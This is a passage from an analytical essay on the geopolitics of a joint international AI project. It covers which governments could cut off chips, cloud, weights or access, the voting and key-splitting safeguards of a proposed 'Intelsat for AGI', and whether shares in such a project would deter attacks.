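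A threat against one country would also be easier to carry out than the June order was. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, but it could probably identify a country's government agencies and large companies from their contracts and billing addresses. Cutting off only those customers would spare American users and cost the company much less. The US government would still risk driving other countries toward Chinese models. Rozenshtein thought fear of damaging confidence in the American AI industry gave the government a reason to end the June ban quickly.

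## Where one member could cut off the others in a joint AI project

An American company ran the models that foreign customers lost in June 2026, so the US government needed only one letter to cut them off. A joint AI project would change who owned the models, but it would still need chips, electricity, software and engineers. A government that controlled any of these could withhold it from the other members. The table shows which governments could do this in late 2026. Its timings are rough estimates, because few of these cutoffs have happened.

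| What the project needs | Who controls it | How a government could deny it | When that would hurt | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced kind | Ban on sales or servicing | Within months without servicing, within years without new machines | None for the most advanced chips |
| AI chips | Nvidia (US), with TSMC (Taiwan) as manufacturer | Refusal of export licenses | Over one or two years | Stockpiles, or weaker Chinese chips |
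| Data centers and power | The state where they stand | Seizure, or a power cut | At once | Spare sites in other countries |
| Cloud services | Mostly three American companies | Sanctions, or an order to the company | At once, or after a notice period | Smaller providers, or the project's own software |
| Model weights | The developer | Keeping the only copy | At once | A stored copy and chips to run it |
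| Updates and staff | The developer and its government | Stopping or altering updates, recalling engineers | Over months | Another developer |
| Access for users | The developer and its government | Blocking accounts | Within hours | Open-weight models |

### Chipmaking machines and chips

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results. Four equal suppliers score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition authorities regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled these scores for the inputs to AI as of July 2026 and found that they are higher for inputs further from the user. The use of leading models scores about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410. The fast memory that AI chips need comes from three companies and scores 4,174. TSMC does about 90 percent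 of the packaging that joins this memory to processors, so that step scores 8,100. Gallium scores 9,804 because China produces 99 percent of it. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, score 10,000.

The score for cloud services understates the US government's power because it counts companies under the same government as separate suppliers. The three largest providers are all American and have 63 percent of the market. If they were counted as one supplier, they alone would score 3,969.

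Some of these inputs are such a small part of a chip's cost that a higher price would do little harm. If gallium made up 0.1 percent of the cost, a tenfold price rise would make the chip 0.9 percent more expensive. But a factory with no gallium could not make the chip.

ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives the United States a legal means of restricting their sale. This weakens the position that ASML's monopoly might otherwise give the Netherlands in a joint project. The MATCH Act, which Congress may attach to its annual defense bill, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on their companies, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The bill covers servicing as well as sales, so it would also affect machines already in Chinese factories. IO+'s *ASML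 caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that it could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26, "We will not simply be told what to do," and said his government would ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*). The Netherlands also criticized American restrictions in 2023, but it introduced its own controls on ASML that year and has tightened them several times since. The MATCH Act is closer to coercion than the June order because it combines a demand on allied governments with a penalty for refusing, while the June order placed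 no demands on them.

American law also restricts how chips are used after delivery. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in a technical unit, equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also applies when an owner later changes how it uses the chips, and data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipments. A member of a joint project could therefore own and host a data center and still need American permission to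 serve some customers.

Chips already installed would keep working after a cutoff, so the damage would build gradually. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months, according to Akimitsu. If that continued, a member that matched the leader today and then received no new chips for two years would have one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power.

Members might also depend on suppliers they do not know about. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organizations, but they note that such documents leave out private deals. Governments would probably need to see some of those deals before signing a treaty.

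### Data centers and cloud services

A host state can stop a data center at once by cutting off its power or sending in the police. The other members could move the work only if they had spare machines elsewhere, because getting electricity to new data centers is slow. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. If half of a project's machines were abroad and their hosts shut them down, the United States could not quickly build replacements either, though it could take over data centers that American companies already run.

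A cloud provider can cut off a customer remotely. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts may be accurate, because Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had lost access but did not say who made that decision. Later that year, the court chose to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

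On October 9, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court (ICC). The sanctions cut the court off from dollars, financial services and American technology companies (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). American businesses have six months to end their dealings with it. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Secretary of State Marco Rubio said (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*).

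The United States is not a member of the court and does not host it. The Netherlands, a member that hosts the court, has appealed to the other members to defend it, but cannot make an American company ignore American sanctions. A joint AI project in Europe would face a similar risk if it relied on an American cloud provider. It could run its own software instead, but it would have to build and test that software before a dispute began.

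### Weights, updates and access

A member without its own copy of the model's weights would lose the model as soon as it was cut off. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, now hold the weights of the leading models. Of the 164 frontier models from 2025 in Akimitsu's sample, Chinese organizations released 79 and American ones 68. The November rule abolished the general export category for weights that the United States created in January 2025, but it could probably still restrict them by writing to a single company, as it did in June.

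Even a member with a copy would rely on the developer for improvements, much as F-35 owners rely on American companies for software updates. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, had a similar worry when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow every lawful use of its models. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work.

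The appeals judges decided only that the Pentagon had enough evidence of a risk under a 2018 procurement law, not that Anthropic had done this or planned to. A federal judge in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation was illegal punishment for the company's criticism of the Pentagon. The appeals ruling may not last, since Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

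Still, the fear is reasonable with any developer. Nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden change, so whoever trains the next version could make it refuse certain tasks or do them badly. If the Pentagon doubts a company subject to American law, Germany or Japan would have more reason to doubt a company outside their jurisdiction.

The Pentagon could at least switch to other suppliers. It still gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). That deadline suggests that a large organization needs months to change models even when competitors are available.

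A member of a joint project might have no competitor to turn to. Advocates hope that banning rival projects would reduce racing, but a ban would also remove the alternatives that make it easier for a member to leave. Members could still fall back on open-weight models. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. These models would fall behind the project's if China accepted the ban, and if it didn't, the project would still have a rival.

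### Votes in Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat for AGI, a plan William MacAskill wrote for Forethought, combines voting rules with technical safeguards against some of these cutoffs. He expects many of the details to be wrong and includes them for others to criticize. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chipmaking. The plan excludes Taiwan as a founder to make Chinese membership more likely, so the project would depend on Taiwanese factories without giving Taiwan a founder's rights.

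The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other founders would together own 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies and individuals would have no votes.

The United States could therefore win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the models, what limits to place on their behavior, when to release them and how to enforce the treaty. The founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they needed. Founders other than the United States would average slightly less than 2 percent each, so losing one of average size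 would defeat a proposal that no country outside the founders supported.

The requirement that six founders agree would protect the smaller ones better than their votes would. The United States would need the support of five others, and New Zealand's support would count as much as Japan's. The four chipmaking countries could together block a decision, since only five founders would be left. The United States could block any major decision alone, because everyone else combined would have at most 48 percent of the votes.

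But the draft treaty attached to the plan omits the six-founder requirement. Without it, the United States would need only another 14.7 percent of the votes. A single country that had bought 15 percent could supply them, even if all the other founders objected. At the original Intelsat, Canada, Australia and Japan could similarly help the United States overcome European opposition.

The draft also leaves open whether shares without votes count toward the total, which could matter more than the voting threshold itself. Suppose companies bought 22 of the 23 percent on sale. If the treaty counted only voting shares, 78 percent would remain, and the American 52 percent would be exactly two-thirds of that, enough for the United States to meet the voting requirement for every major decision by itself. If the treaty counted all shares, the United States would still need 14.7 of the other 26 percent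 that carried votes.

Some cutoffs might not require a major decision. The plan's list of major decisions does not include allocating computing time, hiring staff or granting security clearances, so the United States could presumably decide these with its 52 percent. A member that had to wait months for computing time would lose much of its access without any vote to exclude it. Unlike CERN, the project would also have no immunity from its hosts' laws under the draft treaty. The project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the Commerce Department could, without consulting the project's board, order that company to stop serving the other members.

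The founders would replace these rules within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. When the original Intelsat renegotiated its rules, the United States accepted less control because everyone had expected its lead to shrink. A lead in AGI might grow instead, leaving the other founders with less bargaining power.

### Splitting the key to the weights

Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To stop the United States from taking the model, Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, "if technically feasible". At least six founders would have to combine their parts to unlock the weights.

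Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. The project draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step. It tells the first government the height after one step (10), the second the height after two (13) and the third the height after three (16). Any two governments can combine their numbers to draw the line and see where it starts. A single government can't tell where the line starts, because lines through one point can start at any height. A six-of-nine rule works the same way, with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use much larger numbers and special arithmetic, so that five parts reveal nothing about the key.

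The organization that manages the internet's domain names uses this method. It has divided a backup key among seven people, any five of whom can recover it. In a joint AI project, each founder could also store a complete encrypted copy of the weights. If the United States cut the others off, six of them could unlock a copy and run it on the machines outside the United States.

The split key protects only a stored copy of the model. A chip has to use the unencrypted weights to run the model, and the country where the chip is located may be able to copy them. Suppose six founders unlock a model in January for a data center in Virginia, and five of them change their minds in March. Taking back their parts of the key would have no effect, because the machines would no longer need the key. The weights would also be exposed during training, which can take months.

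Some processors reduce this risk by keeping data encrypted whenever it leaves the chip. They can also prove to a distant government which software they are running before they receive the key. But in October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the computer's memory. With those keys, they could fake the proof needed for protected computing on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical tampering, which a host state could do easily and with much better equipment.

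A project could also split a running model between two countries, with half of its calculations done in Virginia and half in the Netherlands. The model produces text in small pieces, and each piece would require a round trip across the Atlantic, which takes about a tenth of a second. An answer of 1,000 pieces would take about 100 seconds longer. Neither host could run the model alone, but either could stop it, as with the American and Russian sections of the space station.

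### Shutdown switches for every founder

Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If the United States seized the machines after the project had developed AGI, another founder could turn them off. Cutting the power would also erase the unencrypted weights in the machines' memory, and six founders would have to agree before the machines could load them again. That requirement would not stop the United States if it had already made an unencrypted copy.

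A switch that deters seizure would also let each founder coerce the others. New Zealand, for example, could stop work that the eight other founders had approved, or threaten to do so unless it received something in return. Stopping the work would end its own access too, so the threat would be most credible from a founder that gained little from the project or feared what it was building.

Accidents and hackers would add to the danger. If each of the nine switches had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongful use in a year, the chance of at least one unwanted shutdown would be about 17 percent. If a shutdown required three founders, the chance would fall below 0.1 percent. But a government planning a seizure could then prevent a shutdown by winning over or intimidating six of the other eight founders, instead of all eight.

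The host could also disable an ordinary off switch, since soldiers in control of the building could cut the cable or replace the controller. It would be safer to use chips that stop unless they receive new approval every week, because cutting the cable would then shut them down. Researchers have proposed chips that need regular approval, but no frontier AI project is known to run on them. If every founder had to approve, any one of them could stop the project by doing nothing, whereas four would have to refuse together if six approvals were enough.

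| Safeguard | Available now | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rules | Supermajorities and vetoes | A treaty that includes the six-founder rule and settles how to count non-voting shares |
| Machines in several countries | Large data centers in several founding countries | A joint network with half its capacity outside the United States |
| Split key | Reliable methods for stored data | Use for a frontier model owned by several governments |
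| Protection of running weights | Processors that encrypt data outside the chip | Protection from a host that can tamper with the machines |
| Shutdown switches | Remote power controls | Switches that a hostile host cannot bypass |
| Weekly approval | Similar checks in commercial software | AI chips that several governments trust to enforce it |

Until better hardware exists, the other founders' strongest protection may be the equipment they supply. Forethought lists threats to withhold chips and lithography machines among the reasons the United States might agree to join. But it also suggests that supplying countries might promise to sell their most advanced chips only to the project. They would lose that leverage if the promise were unconditional, so the treaty could let them suspend deliveries if the United States seized the data centers or cut off a founder. Even then, the United States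 would be less exposed, because it could block access within hours, while a halt in deliveries might take a year or more to cause serious harm.

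## Whether a share in a joint AI project would deter an attack

Voting rules, split keys and shutdown switches would protect the members of a joint AI project from one another. Many advocates also hope that a rival with a share in the project would not attack it. An attack could mean striking a data center with missiles, corrupting a training run, stealing the weights or seizing machines on the attacker's own territory.

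Suppose China owned a fifth of a project with data centers in several countries. If it attacked them, it would destroy part of its own property and lose its access to the model. Its engineers would work on the project, so its leaders would know what the project was building and would not have to assume the worst. China would also own part of any AGI the project produced, so it would have less to fear from losing the race, which would remove much of its motive for a preventive attack.

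A member that attacked the project would lose its own share, a more direct loss than the one in Angell's argument. But a share is worth little to a state that expects to lose it anyway. A member's engineers would also learn when the project was about to succeed and where its machines were, which would help a saboteur.

### Deterrence by threats of sabotage

Some researchers think rivals can restrain one another without sharing anything. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", whose title refers to AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarize the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into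 an insurmountable advantage. If each side expected this, neither would try for dominance. This standoff is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Critics doubt that states could carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had already criticized the idea, argues that the threat "just isn't credible" because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. States would also have to know how far their rivals had progressed, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues is harder than the plan's creators admit. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting frontier AI, discusses an earlier proposal to destroy illegal data centers by airstrike. That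 proposal assumed that other states could detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI development for a while but not to stop it permanently.

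The comparison with nuclear weapons has a further problem, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If π is 90 percent, a prize worth more than about 122 justifies a strike. If π is 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. A reliable ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting safe. In a race to AGI, the model assumes, the loser could not retaliate because the winner would dominate it completely. If the winner lost control of its AI, the loser would suffer as well.

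Defenders of MAIM can answer that the sabotage would happen before anyone had AGI, while both sides could still retaliate. But leaders would then have to act when the evidence of danger was weakest. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless activity. They think leaders might take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

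Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other would do. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called the lack of a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap. It recommended that Washington commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions. For now, MAIM is better understood as a threat that states might make than as one known to restrain them.

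### Conditions for a share to work

A share in a joint AI project could deter an attack only if the share were large, its owner expected to keep it, members could detect secret projects, and no member could gain more by seizing the joint project than by sharing it.

The size of the share matters because a state will compare it with what it could gain or lose by acting alone. Under Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI, most founders would own around 2 percent. A share that size might be a good investment, but it would hardly compensate a major power for falling permanently behind.

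It is harder to make a state confident that it will keep its share. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise might be believable today because the United States would lose money and allies by breaking it. If AI later multiplied the country's wealth and military power, those losses could become trivial. A new president might also want different things.

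Spending money to show good intentions would not help much, because an aggressive government would spend it too if this kept others from attacking while it grew stronger. Patell and Guest consider collateral more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. The data centers outside the United States in Forethought's plan could serve as collateral. But they would have to be worth more than the United States could gain by breaking its promise, and a much stronger United States might take them back by force.

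However, rivals may not need complete reassurance. Patell and Guest note that rivals will probably be unsure whether AI can give anyone lasting dominance, whether the United States will get it first, and whether it would abuse that position. A modest increase in trust could then be enough to prevent an attack.

Members would also need to know that nobody was training a competing model in secret. Detecting secret training is feasible while it requires enormous data centers, but it will get harder. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 64,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in four years. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let states build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

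Having several members could make a seizure less likely. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suppose that a democratic country's leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If four such leaders had to cooperate to take over the project, the chance that all four had these ambitions would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. This assumes their ambitions are independent and none could succeed alone. A host state with half the machines on its territory might not need anyone's cooperation, so the location of the machines probably matters more than the number of members.

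### A worked example

The formula used earlier for Japan in 1941 shows how these conditions interact. A state attacks if it thinks its chance of continued access is below (A − C)/(T − C). Here T is the value of continued access, C is what the state has left after a cutoff, and A is what it expects from attacking. Suppose A is 40 in each of these cases:

| Position of the state | T | C | Attacks if its confidence in continued access is below |
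|---|---|---|---|
| Its own AI program, with imported chips | 60 | 30 | 0.33 |
| A joint project that replaced its program | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A joint project, with its own fallback | 100 | 30 | 0.14 |

A state that gives up its own program to join the project becomes more likely to attack, even though joining raises T from 60 to 100, because a cutoff would leave it with nothing. Without a fallback, the project would have to be worth 120, twice as much as the state's own program, to bring the threshold back to 0.33. A fallback worth only 10 would have the same effect.

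A ban on rival projects, meant to reduce racing, would take away the members' fallbacks. A compromise could let each member keep a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it, but not enough to train a better model. Members would then have to check that none of the others was secretly adding chips.

The example may be unfair to the joint project because it keeps A at 40 throughout. If an attack would also destroy the attacker's own property, A might fall to 30. The threshold without a fallback would then be 0.30, slightly lower than for a separate program, and with a fallback it would be zero. But if the attacker could capture working machines and the weights, A might rise to 60 and the threshold without a fallback to 0.60. A vote and inside information could make a member more confident of continued access, so its confidence might stay above even a higher threshold. All these numbers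 are invented and show only that a more valuable share can make an attack more or less likely, depending on what else changes.

### States left outside

China would be outside the two most detailed plans for an American-led project, at least at first. The nine founding members in Forethought's plan are the United States and eight of its partners. Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He would also allow states to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

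This restriction would give the project a means of enforcement, because otherwise a state could refuse to join, buy the same chips and race. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas the goods covered by nuclear export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. A chip ban would therefore be difficult to evade. A state that lost access would also have a clear way to regain it, by accepting regulation and inspections. That is a smaller concession than the withdrawal from China that Washington demanded of Japan.

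The ban could still provoke the states it was meant to restrain. Suppose that, after a cutoff, the ban reduced what a state with its own program could achieve from 30 to 10. With A still at 40 and T at 60, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.60, so the state might attack even if it thought it more likely than not that it would keep its access. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

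China's behavior so far is more reassuring. It has faced strict American chip controls since 2022 and has responded by developing its own chips and restricting rare earth exports, without attacking anyone. It has more substitutes than Japan had, and a war with the United States could become nuclear. A complete cutoff just before AGI would be a harder test of this restraint.

MacAskill and Hadshar think excluded countries might steal model weights, neglect safety or launch strikes if they thought the project would become a world government. They propose offering these countries major benefits from AGI and credible assurances of sovereignty. In the example, an outsider that received valuable benefits and kept its own program would be much like a member with a fallback, and so fairly unlikely to attack. But it could still race the project, and it would have little reason to trust the assurances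 without some of the collateral that Patell and Guest describe.

### The case for and against including China

The practical objection to a joint project is that neither the United States nor China seems close to accepting one. MacAskill and Hadshar think that the United States would have to give up too much power in a global project and that pushing for one could lead it to build AGI alone. Bostrom thinks it a remote possibility that both countries would close their own programs in favor of a shared one. He also worries that a project with staff from all over the world would struggle to protect its models and methods from espionage.

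MacAskill and Hadshar also consider it undesirable to give authoritarian governments much formal power over AGI. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a democratic coalition. This is weak evidence about China, because China is not among the countries they list and citizens' opinions don't show how their government would vote. A better reason for caution is that an authoritarian member with a veto could block limits on surveillance or repression. According to Forethought, most of the benefit of an international project comes from having a monopoly on AGI and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Chinese membership could help with the monopoly but might make it harder to protect democracy.

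One argument for including China is that its share would do more to prevent an attack than all the other founders' shares combined, because China has the means to sabotage a project and to build a rival one. Canada and the Netherlands are unlikely to attack an American data center, whether or not they own part of it. If a coalition controls the whole chip supply chain and excludes China, Beijing may see it as the bid for dominance that a joint project was supposed to prevent.

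Rendall and colleagues offer some support for trying to cooperate. They argue that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies' habit of publishing model weights fits poorly with a plan to monopolize the technology. But they compare a shared monopoly to the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which failed, and think joint safety research has a better chance. Such research might help the first developer keep control of its AI, although it would give China no large asset to lose.

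### Shares in companies

Bostrom's open global investment model would offer rivals a share without asking them to join a government project. China could buy shares in American AI companies, perhaps up to 20 percent of any one company, and keep its own laboratories. This resembles the case in the worked example where a rival has both a share and a fallback. Even if the US government withheld the best models, so that the investment raised T only to 70, the threshold would be 0.25, compared with 0.33 for a separate program alone.

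The model would therefore reduce the incentive to attack without requiring a ban on Chinese AI. It would do less to stop racing, since China would keep its own program.

Shareholders would also depend heavily on the host state's promise not to take their property. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and China would expect similar treatment in a war over Taiwan. The threat of a freeze could discourage China from attacking, but not if China already expected to lose its shares even if it held back.

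Bostrom suggests several protections. Companies could use foreign holding companies, governments could sign investment treaties, and data centers could require regular approval from a group of foreign governments, any two-thirds of which could halt the machines. He also hopes that politicians and wealthy people in many countries would own shares and oppose confiscation because it would cost them money.

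However, private ownership may not reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. If Chinese leaders still think this way, they may see a share in an American company as a share in something their rival controls. Bostrom concedes that China might prefer a treaty-based project for this reason. He thinks a rival might eventually step back from the race and rely on its shares if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous for everyone.
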